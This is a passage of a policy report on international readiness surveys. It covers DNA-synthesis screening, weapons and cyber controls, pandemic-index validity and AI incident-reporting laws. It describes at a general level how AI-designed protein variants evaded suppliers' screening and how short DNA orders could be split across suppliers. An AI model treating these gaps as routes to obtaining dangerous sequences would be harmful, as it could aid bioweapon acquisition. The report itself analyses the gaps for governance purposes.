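The 43 are the 42 members of the Australia Group, an informal association of governments that coordinate their export controls, and Singapore, which follows the group's list without belonging to it. A supplier in one of these countries needs a licence to export certain sequences, so in practice it has to screen foreign orders for them.

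Export controls still leave large gaps. They don't apply to customers in the supplier's own country, and Singapore's law on domestic transfers lists only natural pathogens. Berman also notes that American suppliers need no licence to ship many of the listed agents to other Australia Group members. The controls also rely on lists, so a dangerous sequence that isn't listed can pass. The Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities* describes a Microsoft-led study that used AI tools to design variants of known proteins of concern. The variants got past suppliers' screening, and the researchers worked with four suppliers to improve it before publishing.

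The last row of the table depends on a legal argument. The Biological Weapons Convention covers biological agents "whatever their origin or method of production" and obliges its parties to take any measures necessary to prevent their use as weapons. Berman argues that this obligation now includes screening, so a country without it may be in breach. The wording supports this reading, but almost no state has acted as though the treaty required screening, and the convention also requires its parties to share biological materials and technology for peaceful purposes. A survey that coded all 188 parties as covered would be recording a duty that the treaty arguably places on states, and no supplier would take that duty as an instruction to check its orders.

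Many countries lack even the general laws that screening rules could build on. Berman cites the 2021 Global Health Security Index, in which outside researchers assessed 195 countries, as finding that more than 100 had no biosecurity framework and about 40 had an extremely limited one. Berman also writes that 178 countries scored below 50 out of 100 on biosecurity "and lack biosecurity laws". This conflicts with the first statement, which is the better guide to how many countries have no rules at all, because a country can score below 50 and still have some law.

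In Africa, part of the problem is that no institution has clear responsibility for overseeing synthetic DNA. Masisi, Atsama Amougou and colleagues (2026), in *Governing synthetic biology and artificial intelligence (AI) convergence*, found that its biosafety bodies concentrate on the physical safety of laboratories and have no operational framework for auditing the screening of DNA sequences. The African Union development agency's AI roadmap has no guidelines on it either. A survey that recorded only whether a country had a biosafety authority and an AI strategy would miss these gaps.

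#### The American funding rule

The American rule in the second row has changed several times, which makes it a good test of how a survey handles dates. A 2024 White House framework required federally funded researchers, from 26 April 2025, to buy only from suppliers that screened. On 5 May, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, but they missed the deadline. According to the Arms Control Association, the National Institutes of Health said it would follow the old version, while other organisations put it on hold. Berman treats the framework as still in force during this period. A coder working in September 2025 could have justified either "yes" or "unclear", depending on whether the question was about the text or what agencies were doing.

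The technical standard was also changing. Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, reported on 2 October that under a change due on 13 October, DNA suppliers would have to look for sequences with dangerous functions instead of sequences that resemble those on a government list. The government had not yet issued the guidance it had promised.

*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report based on coverage in *Science*, describes a policy on synthetic DNA that the US government published on 5 November 2026. Federally funded researchers must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from officially approved suppliers, which must verify their customers and screen orders. The policy takes effect in stages over 340 days.

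Experts quoted in the same report welcomed the policy but named several weaknesses. Kevin Esvelt of MIT noted that it requires screening only for sequences of at least 50 base pairs (the units of DNA), so someone could order shorter pieces from different suppliers and join them. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that it covers only new benchtop machines, not the many already in laboratories. Drew Endy of Stanford doubted that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which must do much of the work, would have enough money.

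The policy also reaches only part of the market. Estimates cited by Berman suggest that federally funded institutions make up about three-quarters of American customers for synthetic DNA. That is good coverage from one funding rule, and suppliers that screen for these customers may well do so for everyone. But a private buyer can still look for a supplier that doesn't. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* argues that Congress should close this gap. (NTI is the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit organisation.)

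Some suppliers also want mandatory screening. Gammack, who represents a company that screens its orders, complains in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that suppliers can win customers from companies that screen by skipping the expense. A federal bill introduced in February 2026 would require screening. California's legislature passed a state version earlier, but the governor vetoed it, citing its cost and questioning whether state rules suited an international problem.

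Legislators elsewhere are considering stronger rules. New Zealand's bill would make it a crime not to screen orders. The European Commission's December 2025 proposal would require suppliers to refuse suspicious orders and report them to a national contact point, in effect a duty to report near misses. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that American market-access rules may do more than diplomacy to spread screening abroad, because foreign suppliers want American customers.

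#### Suppliers and market share

Screening coverage appears much lower when measured by supplier than by market share. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) report in *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* that only a small fraction of more than 700 known suppliers have screening that outsiders can identify. Yet the 36 members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group whose members agree to screen, hold about 80 percent of the world market, according to Berman. That market share may be out of date, since the Arms Control Association attributes the same 80 percent to a 2017 estimate. Undercover test orders have also shown that not all members screen consistently.

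Even if the 80 percent figure is accurate, it is a poor measure of safety. A terrorist doesn't choose a supplier at random, and could try several until one fills the order. If one competent supplier in five failed to screen, the chance of finding such a supplier would be much higher than 20 percent. Weighting by market share works well for accidents, which tend to happen where there is more activity, but it can be badly misleading for deliberate misuse.

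### Weapons of mass destruction

UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, requires all UN members to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other non-state groups. States must control the production, use, storage and transfer of the relevant materials, control exports and punish violations. A Security Council committee records each country's laws in a standard table called a matrix.

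The rows of the matrix list the obligations, such as securing materials in storage. The columns separate nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and separate the legal framework from enforcement. The committee's experts fill in the matrix mainly from a government's own reports, but also use other official information. A cross means that they found a relevant measure, and a question mark means that the government's reference was incomplete or possibly irrelevant. This is better than a plain yes or no because it separates doubtful evidence from missing evidence.

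In the matrix, however, "enforcement" refers largely to the civil or criminal penalties that the law provides, so a country can have a cross for enforcement without ever having inspected a laboratory or prosecuted a smuggler. Comparing the two columns shows whether prohibitions have penalties attached, but gives little evidence of whether anyone applies them. The committee states that a cross does not mean that a country has met its obligations, and that the matrices are not a measure of compliance.

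The committee's comprehensive review of 2022 found that biological controls were particularly weak. About 40 percent of UN members, or roughly 77 of 193, had a national export control list for biological materials, which is considerably more countries than belong to the Australia Group. States had adopted only about a quarter of the possible measures for transfers within their borders. This second figure is a share of boxes in the matrices rather than of countries, so it could mean that every country had adopted a quarter of the measures or that a quarter of countries had adopted all of them.

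Biological controls lag behind chemical ones partly because the treaties differ. The Chemical Weapons Convention has an international inspectorate, and its members must declare relevant facilities and pass laws to implement the treaty. As Masisi and colleagues note, the Biological Weapons Convention has no comparable system for verifying compliance. Governments therefore face less outside pressure to write detailed rules, and outsiders have less information to check them against.

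In November 2022, the Security Council extended the committee's mandate for ten years. The matrices are still useful for finding countries that need help, since the committee can match a government that lacks a law with another that offers assistance. Berman proposes adding support for DNA screening to this work. The matrices would first need to be more specific, because a cross for controlling the transfer of biological agents does not show whether the control covers synthetic ones.

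### Cybersecurity

Cybersecurity surveys are more relevant to emergencies because they cover response teams as well as laws. The UN's International Telecommunication Union (ITU) produces the Global Cybersecurity Index. Governments answer a questionnaire and supply supporting documents, which ITU staff check. The index's five parts cover law, technical measures, organisation, training and cooperation.

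The 2024 edition, which covers 194 countries, found that 177 had at least one regulation on data protection, privacy or reporting data breaches, but only 139 had an active national computer incident response team, the specialists who help to contain a serious cyberattack. That is 38 fewer countries with an institution that might act in an emergency than with a rule. The comparison is rough because the 177 include countries whose regulations were still in progress, and because a country with a privacy law may not require reporting of an attack that leaks no personal data.

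The 139 teams vary widely in skill, and counting them doesn't show which would respond to an incident on a weekend. The index also doesn't separate the leading countries very well, since 46 countries are in the top tier, with at least 95 points out of 100. ITU describes the index as a measure of countries' commitment to cybersecurity, which seems fair.

In 2021, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which brings together central banks, finance ministries and regulators from major economies, conducted a narrower survey of how financial authorities require banks and other firms to report cyber incidents. Most of the problems it found came from differences among the many rules. Authorities differed in what they counted as a reportable incident, how they measured its severity, how quickly they required firms to report it and how they used the information.

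Differences in reporting rules can slow down a response. American banking regulators require a bank to notify them within 36 hours of determining that a serious incident has occurred. Under the EU's rules for financial firms, the first notice is due within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after the firm becomes aware of it. An international bank therefore has to work out which deadlines have started in each place, often with the same engineers who are trying to stop the attack.

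The FSB's survey led to recommendations in 2023 for making reports more alike, an updated glossary of cyber terms the same year, and a common template in 2025, the Format for Incident Reporting Exchange. Firms can use the template to give different authorities the same information in the same form, although each authority still sets its own thresholds and deadlines. The format was finished about four years after the survey, even though it covered a single sector whose regulators already met regularly. Governments that route AI incidents through financial or cyber reporting systems will inherit this progress along with the remaining differences between authorities.

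### What recurs, and where AI differs

General laws were more common than specific ones in both biotechnology cases, but they worked much better for genome editing. Canada's ban applies to any technique that produces a genetic change descendants can inherit. Most laws on dangerous pathogens rely on lists, so they don't cover a new sequence that does the same harm as a listed one. A coder may therefore learn more from an older law's wording than from its age. An AI law that covers any system causing serious harm resembles the Canadian ban, while one that covers only models trained with a certain amount of computing power is closer to a pathogen list.

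Countries had usually made more progress on laws than on enforcement and institutions. He Jiankui's experiment, the 1540 matrices and the shortage of cyber response teams all fit this pattern. Synthetic DNA is an exception, because several large suppliers agreed to screen orders in 2009. The United States published the first government guidance a year later, and it was much longer before any government made screening a condition of funding. A survey of laws alone would have missed most of the screening taking place. The same could happen with frontier AI, because some developers test their models and share information about incidents without being legally required to.

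Incompatible definitions caused the most trouble in cybersecurity and very little in genome editing. Whether someone has implanted an edited embryo is a fairly simple question, but the severity of a cyberattack may be unclear for days. AI incidents are probably more like cyberattacks in this respect, so a researcher who models an AI survey on the genome-editing one can expect more borderline answers and less agreement between coders.

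More than 700 companies supply synthetic DNA, but only a few develop the most capable AI models, so rules in a handful of countries could cover most frontier development. This makes the problem of the weakest supplier less serious for AI, at least until developers release models that anyone can download, which users can then run in countries with no relevant law. There are also far more deployers than developers, and many incidents will begin with deployers.

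The comparison is also weak on treaties. People surveying biological and chemical weapons laws can start from obligations that nearly every country has accepted, and the 1540 committee has more than two decades of government reports to draw on. No AI treaty has comparable membership or a committee that records each country's measures. Anyone surveying AI incident rules therefore has to choose a standard before measuring countries against it, and governments that score badly will find that standard easier to dispute.

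Finally, a supplier has to ship DNA to its customer, so it has time to check the order and customs officers have a chance to stop the parcel. An AI agent can cross several borders in seconds. Much of the apparent coverage in the DNA and weapons surveys consists of export licences and border controls, which would do little to stop an agent that is already running. Cyber response teams are a closer comparison for that task, but of everything the older surveys cover, these teams have the least evidence of how well they work.

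## Whether readiness scores predict how countries perform

In October 2019, researchers published a ranking of how well 195 countries were prepared for epidemics. Within six months, almost all of them were dealing with COVID-19. Few readiness surveys have been tested on such a large scale so soon after publication, and researchers still disagree about how well the ranking predicted countries' performance.

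Predictive validity is the degree to which a score given before an event matches performance during it. Stoto, Nelson and Kraemer (2023), in *Does it matter that standard preparedness indices did not predict COVID-19 outcomes?*, give the example of hospitals: if ratings for infection control are valid, highly rated hospitals should have fewer deaths after surgery. Researchers usually express the match as a correlation coefficient, r, which ranges from −1 to 1. A useful readiness score should correlate negatively with deaths, because better-prepared countries should lose fewer people. If r is close to zero, knowing a country's score doesn't help predict its death rate.

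### The Global Health Security Index and COVID-19

The ranking was the Global Health Security Index, a joint project of NTI and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, with research by the Economist Intelligence Unit. The announcement, *Inaugural Global Health Security Index Finds No Country Is Prepared for Epidemics or Pandemics* (2019), reports that 110 researchers spent a year collecting and checking answers to 140 questions about each country. They used only public information, so a country got no credit for a capacity it hadn't documented publicly. Governments could check the data. Five of the index's six categories cover prevention, detection, response, the health system and compliance with international norms. The sixth, "risk environment", covers wider conditions such as political stability and the effectiveness of government.

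The average score on the Global Health Security Index was 40.2 out of 100, and the United States came first with 83.5. The table shows eight of the countries covered in *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses* (Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues, 2020), with the deaths each had reported by 15 May 2020.

| Country | Rank in 2019 | Score | Reported COVID-19 deaths per million |
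|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 83.5 | 260 |
| United Kingdom | 2 | 77.9 | 495 |
| Netherlands | 3 | 75.6 | 326 |
| Australia | 4 | 75.5 | 4 |
| South Korea | 9 | 70.2 | 5 |
| Japan | 21 | 59.8 | 6 |
| New Zealand | 35 | 54.0 | 4 |
| Iceland | 58 | 46.3 | 29 |

Abbey and colleagues ranked 36 OECD members on cases, deaths, tests and recoveries, weighted equally, and compared this ranking with the countries' ranks on the index. The correlation was −0.41. Both rankings ran from best to worst, so countries rated as better prepared tended to do worse.

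Some of the data behind this result were poor. New Zealand's recovery rate appears as 124 percent, while the rates for Norway, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom are all below 1 percent, presumably because those countries weren't tracking recoveries. Norway had the 16th-lowest death rate but came 26th overall, largely for this reason. But the pattern also appears when only deaths are counted. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* reports a correlation of 0.31 between index scores and deaths per million up to July 2020, meaning that countries with higher scores tended to have higher death rates.

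NTI's *Risky Business* replies that the United States' top score on the index did not mean it was adequately prepared. This is a fair reading, because the index's main finding was that no country was fully prepared, but it does not explain why so many countries with lower scores did better.

### Adjusting for missing deaths and age

Reported deaths are a biased measure of performance. A country with good laboratories and death records records a larger share of its COVID-19 deaths, and those same laboratories and records raise its readiness score. Rich countries, which tend to score well, also have older populations, and old people were much more likely to die of the disease. Both problems make well-prepared countries seem to have performed worse than they did.

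Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, tried to correct for both in 183 countries. They replaced reported deaths with excess deaths, the number of deaths from all causes in 2020 and 2021 above what would have been normal. Their estimates came from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), an American research institute. They then calculated a comparative mortality ratio for each country:

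comparative mortality ratio = excess deaths ÷ Σuᵢpᵢ

Here uᵢ is the COVID-19 death rate of Americans in age group i, and pᵢ is the number of people in that age group in the country. The denominator is the number of deaths the country would have had if its people had died at American rates. A ratio below 1 means the country had fewer deaths than that.

The invented example below uses reference rates of 1 death per 1,000 people under 65 and 10 per 1,000 people aged 65 or over.

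| | Older country | Younger country |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 10 million | 10 million |
| Share aged 65 or over | 20% | 4% |
| Reported COVID-19 deaths | 20,000 | 3,400 |
| Excess deaths | 21,000 | 17,000 |
| Deaths expected at reference rates | 28,000 | 13,600 |
| Comparative mortality ratio | 0.75 | 1.25 |

The country with the younger population did about six times better on reported deaths. Most of that difference disappears when the comparison uses excess deaths, and adjusting for age reverses it.

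The real data showed a similar pattern. The correlation between the index and excess deaths per person was 0.11, too weak to distinguish from chance. With the comparative mortality ratio it was −0.39, the direction one would expect if preparedness helped. After also adjusting for national income, Ledesma and colleagues found that the ratio was 0.21 lower for each additional 5 points on the index. They used the 2021 edition, whose researchers could have learned from the first year of the pandemic, but the 2019 edition gave nearly identical results.

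*Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, a 2024 paper by some of the same researchers, separates the effects of correcting for missing deaths and for age. For each 10 percent increase in the index, reported death rates 300 days after a country's first reported case were 3 percent higher. Death rates were 7 percent lower after correction for missing deaths, and 10 percent lower after correction for age as well. Only the last difference was close to statistically significant, so the evidence for a benefit at 300 days is modest.

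The result also depends on the date of the comparison. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, compared scores with deaths per person in major EU countries and the United Kingdom. Early in the pandemic, countries with higher scores had more deaths per person (r = 0.52). By the end of 2020 there was no correlation, and by July 2021 countries with higher scores had fewer deaths per person (r = −0.55). A study from May 2020 partly measured which countries the virus had reached first. By mid-2021, vaccines and many policy changes had also affected the death totals.

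### What the adjustment leaves unexplained

A correlation of −0.39 means the index accounts for about 15 percent (0.39 squared) of the variation between countries in the mortality ratio. That is useful for studying 183 countries together but of little use for predicting how any one country will do.

The United States, for example, had only the 41st-lowest ratio among 57 high-income countries, even after the adjustments. Ledesma and colleagues point to its weaker score for risk environment, which ranked 30th in the same group, and to differing state policies, early rules that delayed testing and mixed messages from officials. Iceland, Australia and New Zealand had some of the lowest ratios. Ledesma and colleagues credit their quick, well-coordinated responses, but all three are also islands, which can close their borders more easily than most countries.

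More seriously, the result depends on whose estimates of excess deaths one uses. When Ledesma and colleagues repeated the analysis with estimates from WHO and *The Economist*, the relationship disappeared. The three sets of estimates differ most in countries with low scores, where IHME's figures are generally two to three times WHO's. Many of these countries do not register deaths reliably, so all three groups had to estimate deaths there with statistical models.

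Ledesma and colleagues suspect that the other two models rely too heavily on reported deaths. They may be right, since a study in Zambia found about ten times as many COVID-19 deaths as the official figures showed. But IHME's model predicts missing deaths from other facts about a country. If those facts overlap with what the index measures, some of the correlation comes from the model. Three of the eight researchers worked at NTI, which helps produce the index, so independent studies would be more valuable.

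In *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) avoided most of the modelling by using only the 59 countries with complete monthly death records. They compared deaths in each year with the country's own earlier trend, which also deals with much of the age problem. Across all 59, countries with higher scores tended to have fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. But when they separated advanced economies from emerging ones, the relationship weakened and was no longer significant in most years.

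This can happen when a score mainly distinguishes rich countries from poorer ones. The advanced economies averaged 58 on the index, compared with 47 for the emerging ones, and had fewer excess deaths. Across all the countries, higher scores would therefore go with fewer deaths even if preparedness made no difference within either group. Jang and colleagues conclude that the index is better understood as a sign of a country's general capacity than as a predictor of deaths among similar countries. That seems the most reasonable reading of the evidence so far, but dividing 59 countries into two groups makes a moderate effect hard to detect, and the sample includes few poor countries, where better preparation may matter most.

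Comparing places within one country removes some of the differences in wealth and national policy. In *State-level public health preparedness indices as predictors of COVID-19 mortality outcomes*, Boyce (2023) compared American states using two preparedness indices and three periods in 2020. In the first period, states with higher scores on both indices reported more deaths. In the second, states with higher scores on one index had fewer excess deaths. None of the other relationships was significant.

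PHCC, a New Zealand public health centre, reports that before the pandemic, each 10-point rise in the Global Health Security Index was associated with a 4.8 percent fall in the proportion of deaths caused by communicable diseases. Rich countries have fewer such deaths anyway, so this correlation may again reflect wealth more than preparation for an emergency.

Stoto and colleagues defend the indices on different grounds. They argue that the indices are meant to find gaps, such as a missing laboratory, that a government can fix and that others can hold it responsible for fixing. A good response may require a laboratory, but leaders also have to use it well and the public has to trust them. On this view, poor performance by a high-scoring country doesn't disprove the index.

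This is a good defence of using the scores as a checklist, but not of ranking countries by them. It also requires some evidence that the checklist items are necessary. If they were, countries without them would nearly always do badly, even if results varied among countries that had them.

### Self-assessments and external evaluations

The International Health Regulations make it possible to compare governments' own scores with those of outsiders. Countries must assess themselves every year, and they can also volunteer for a Joint External Evaluation, in which foreign experts assess a country together with its own officials. WHO introduced these evaluations in 2016, after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, and recommends one every four or five years.

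The earlier comparison by Kandel and colleagues found that self-assessed and external scores were almost equal by 2018. *Estimating global public health security preparedness capacity* (Bishowkarma, Bell and colleagues, 2026) covered a longer period and found a more persistent difference. It matched 108 external evaluations from 93 states with self-assessments from the same year. Self-assessed scores were higher by an average of 20 points in 2016–2017, 8 points in 2018–2020 and 6 points in 2022–2023.

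The difference varied by capacity. Over the whole period, governments rated themselves more than 20 points higher than the evaluators did on early warning surveillance, emergency response and infection control. The difference was smaller for legislation. *An ecological study on the association between International Health Regulations (IHR) core capacity scores* reports an average self-assessment of 57, and the external average was 2.7 out of 5, or about 54 on the same scale. For coordination between ministries, the self-assessed average was about 65 and the external average about 55.

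This is roughly what one would expect, since both sides can assess a law by reading it, but assessing an emergency response means judging whether people can do what the documents require. Bishowkarma and colleagues suggest that officials may treat having a capacity as enough, while outside experts ask whether it works.

By 2022–2023, the two sets of scores no longer differed significantly on 25 of 28 indicators, including legal instruments. One of the three exceptions was the national focal point, the office that WHO must be able to reach at any time. It is the health equivalent of a contact point for AI incidents, which may go unanswered on a Sunday, so it is worrying for governments to overrate it.

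Agreement between the two assessments may have improved less than it appears. Only 22 pairs of assessments came from the latest period, too few to detect small differences reliably. A government that completes both assessments in the same year can also use one to fill in the other. Agreement was closest for countries that scored below 40, so a government that reports serious weaknesses is probably telling the truth. Scores between 40 and 80 need more checking.

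*Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, a 2022 study of 177 countries, notes that WHO found no correlation between external evaluation scores and COVID-19 outcomes in its interim assessment in April 2021. These evaluations agree closely with the Global Health Security Index (r = 0.82), so they may share its weaknesses. Early comparisons with reported deaths had the same problems of age and missing data.

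### Laws on paper and what firms experience

Researchers can compare law and practice more directly in business regulation, where they can ask how long a legal procedure should take and how long it took. Until 2020, the World Bank's Doing Business report ranked up to 190 economies by how easy their rules made it to run a company. Local lawyers and other experts estimated how long a standard, imaginary firm would need to complete each step. The Bank's Enterprise Surveys separately asked managers of real firms how long they had waited.

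*How Business Is Done in the Developing World* (Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett, 2015) compared the legal times for construction permits, operating licences and imports with the times firms reported. The legal times predicted the reported times poorly. Firms often got construction permits much faster than the legal time, and firms in the same country reported very different waits.

Their explanation is that strict rules and weak enforcement leave room for "deals". A firm with connections gets its permit in a week, while its competitor follows the official procedure and waits for months. The legal time describes neither firm well. If the government shortens the procedure, the legal time improves, but officials can keep making deals.

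Some of the difference comes from how the surveys worked. Managers could report a waiting time only if they had applied, so firms that gave up or built without a permit are missing. The imaginary firm was also building a warehouse, which may need more approvals than a typical project. These problems make the exact size of the gap uncertain, but they are unlikely to explain why waits varied so much within countries.

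Similarly, a 24-hour deadline for reporting AI incidents doesn't show how long companies take to report them, or whether the companies with the most to hide report them at all.

### How rankings change what governments do

A government that wants a better rank has a reason to change whatever the raters look at. Shortening a deadline by decree is easy and can raise a score within a year. Training the officials who have to meet the deadline takes much longer and may not affect the score.

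Doing Business assessed most countries by their largest business city, and the biggest countries by two cities. India's government set a public target of reaching the top 50, and the country rose from 142nd in the 2015 edition to 63rd in the 2020 edition. Some of the reforms were substantial, including a new bankruptcy law. But India's ranking used data only from Delhi and Mumbai, so it did not measure whether anything had changed for firms in smaller cities.

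The people who produce a ranking can also come under pressure. The World Bank suspended its Doing Business ranking in August 2020 after finding irregularities in the data, and later identified improper changes affecting China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan. Corrected figures moved China from 78th to 85th in the 2018 edition. In September 2021, outside lawyers reported that staff had altered China's data, apparently under pressure from senior leaders at the Bank, and the Bank ended the series that month. Its replacement, Business Ready, also asks firms about their experience, so a change in the text of a law is less likely to raise a country's score by itself.

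Manipulating data is probably rarer than changing a law to please the raters, but both become more tempting as investors, voters and ministers pay more attention to the rank. Publishing the answer to each question, with its evidence, would help outsiders catch manipulated data. It would do less about governments that pass laws mainly to score well, because the published answers about those laws would be accurate.

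Health scores create similar incentives. The GHS Index's *Tracking Progress and Building Resilience* (2026) reports that the average score in Africa rose from 32.4 in 2021 to 41.5, and describes gains in laboratories, disease surveillance and emergency response. Some of the rise could also come from governments publishing more about capacities they already had, since the original index gave credit only for public evidence. Exercises would help distinguish new capacity from increased publication.

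Scores can also change because the questions change. The GHS Index grew from 140 questions in 2019 to 171 in 2021. Its highest score fell from 83.5 to 75.9, but this does not show that readiness declined by the same amount.

### Which items have the better record

Ledesma and colleagues tested the parts of the index separately, which is more useful to survey designers than testing only the total. The table shows seven of these parts, and its last column gives the change in the mortality ratio for each 5-point increase in a part's score, adjusted for income. The ranges in brackets are confidence intervals, widened to account for the 57 tests the researchers ran.

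| Item | Correlation with mortality ratio | Change per 5 points, allowing for income |
|---|---|---|
| Government effectiveness | −0.60 | −0.21 (−0.32 to −0.10) |
| Access to communications infrastructure | −0.40 | −0.17 (−0.30 to −0.04) |
| Cross-border agreements on emergency response | −0.30 | −0.07 (−0.13 to −0.01) |
| National emergency preparedness plan | −0.23 | −0.05 (−0.11 to 0.01) |
| Exercising response plans | −0.12 | −0.11 (−0.29 to 0.06) |
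| Emergency response operation | −0.03 | −0.06 (−0.16 to 0.04) |
| Compliance with international health reporting and disaster risk reduction | 0.05 | 0.01 (−0.07 to 0.08) |

Government effectiveness has the best record of predicting how countries perform. It belongs to the risk environment category, the only one still associated with lower mortality when Ledesma and colleagues used the WHO and *Economist* estimates. Jang and colleagues also found that risk environment had the largest influence on predicted deaths in 2021, followed by early detection, and that the other four categories added little.

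The evidence that general government capacity predicts how countries perform is fairly consistent, but it comes from comparing countries during a single pandemic. Effective governments differ from ineffective ones in many ways, and adjusting for average income removes only some of these differences. General capacity is also the factor that a health or technology ministry can do least to change. Early detection is easier to improve, and the evidence for it is moderate.

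Written plans and formal compliance are weaker predictors of performance. Countries with a national plan had lower mortality, but the relationship was no longer clear after Ledesma and colleagues adjusted for income. Compliance with international reporting rules showed no relationship with mortality. The COVID-19 studies can't show that laws are useless, because none of these items isolates whether a country had a particular law. Together with the Doing Business comparison, though, they suggest that a survey of legal texts is a poor way to predict performance.

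Exercises are the hardest item to judge. The estimated benefit in the table is about twice that of having a plan, but the interval is so wide that the true effect could be large or zero. In 2019, fewer than 5 percent of countries had a visible requirement to test their emergency operations centres every year, so comparing national scores can't reveal much about the practice. Reviews of individual exercises and real emergencies are a better source, because they can show whether the duty officer answered the phone and what happened next.

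## What a reporting duty for frontier AI incidents must contain

A duty officer can respond only to an incident that someone has reported, and the first people able to notice a frontier AI model misbehaving often work for its developer. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) describes a "detection asymmetry" in which developers can see early signs of danger that outsiders can't, but have the least incentive to report them. This is a good argument for making reporting compulsory, but legislators can still word the duty so loosely that a company could safely ignore it.

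### The four elements

Schwab and colleagues treat a reporting duty as a chain of four elements, and argue that nobody can enforce it in practice if one is missing:

- an addressee, the body that must receive the report
- a trigger, the event that activates the duty
- a deadline for making the report
- a consequence for failing to make it

A reporting duty must specify who receives the report, which incidents must be reported, the deadline, and the penalty for not reporting. If the law names no recipient, a developer can tell a friendly official in one ministry and leave everyone else uninformed. If it doesn't define which incidents count, the developer decides for itself. Without a deadline, a developer that has kept quiet for two months can claim to be still investigating, and without a penalty it loses little by never reporting. European data-protection law includes all four requirements.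 A company that leaks personal data has 72 hours to tell a specified authority and risks a fine if it doesn't.

Schwab and colleagues are probably too strict in arguing that a company can never breach a reporting duty with no stated period. Courts and regulators often have to interpret phrases such as "without undue delay", and a developer that waited six months would have trouble defending itself. A fixed number of days helps most in the first week or two, when an official needs to know whether the company is already late.

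Penalties also need careful design, because people who fear punishment hide their mistakes. Convergence Analysis, a research group, notes that many credit the success of America's Aviation Safety Reporting System to its confidential, voluntary and non-punitive approach. A reasonable compromise is to punish companies for failing to report an incident, but not for reporting one. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission has made clear that a company does not admit wrongdoing by filing a report.

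Because a duty needs all four elements, a survey should not average them. Suppose that 70 percent of countries have an addressee, 70 percent a trigger, 70 percent a deadline and 70 percent a consequence. The average is 70 percent. If the elements occur independently of one another, the share of countries with the full set is much lower:

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.24, or 24 percent

In practice the elements won't be independent, since a legislature that sets a deadline has probably also named an authority. The true share could therefore be higher than 24 percent, but it could also be zero. If each element is present in seven of ten countries, seven countries might have complete duties and three might have nothing. Or eight countries might each lack one element and the other two each lack two, so that no country has a complete duty. The average is 70 percent in both cases.

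A survey should publish the share of countries whose reporting duty contains every required element and list what the others are missing. A government whose law lacks only a reporting deadline can add one with a short amendment.

### The laws that apply to frontier developers

The Future Society, a non-profit organisation, lists California, New York and the EU as the three jurisdictions that require AI incident reporting. New York's law and a similar one in Illinois take effect in January 2027. China relies mainly on its rules for cyber incidents, which apply to AI developers because they operate networks.

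| Law | Who reports | To whom | On what event | How soon | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Serious incident | "Without undue delay" (2 to 15 days under the voluntary Code of Practice) | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
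| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | National authorities, or the AI Office for some systems | Serious incident | 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services, or another appropriate authority if lives are at imminent risk | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | $1 million per violation |
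| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large frontier developers | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | Critical safety incident, defined as in California | 72 hours | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
| China, cyber-incident rules | Network operators | Cyberspace authorities, or sector regulators and police for critical infrastructure | Cyber incident above a severity threshold | 1 hour for critical infrastructure, 4 hours for most others | Set by other laws |

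Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Their providers must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures without "undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. The article sets no deadline in days, but the Code of Practice, which developers can choose to sign, does. Signatories have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The Commission would presumably use these periods as a guide when judging whether other developers had delayed unduly, but a developer that hasn't signed could dispute that.

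Article 73 has its own deadlines, but it applies to high-risk AI systems, such as some of those used in medicine or recruitment, and not to models. In July 2026 the EU amended it through the Digital Omnibus on AI. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* explains that providers of high-risk systems supervised only by the AI Office must now report directly to that office. These are mainly systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* lists exceptions, including systems for law enforcement, border management and the courts. The Omnibus left the deadlines unchanged but postponed most requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 at the earliest, so Article 73 matters less for now, even though it has all the elements a reporting duty needs.

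The AI Office has had the power to enforce the rules for models since 2 August 2026. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes an anonymous inbox that the office also opened for employees and contractors. The inbox could be valuable because insiders are the most likely to know about an incident their employer hasn't reported. The office's public complaints tool does not accept complaints about Article 55, so a member of the public who suspected a developer of hiding an incident would need another route.

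California's SB 53 sets a higher threshold, 10²⁶ operations, and has a narrower list of events. A developer must report a "critical safety incident", which means any of the following:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
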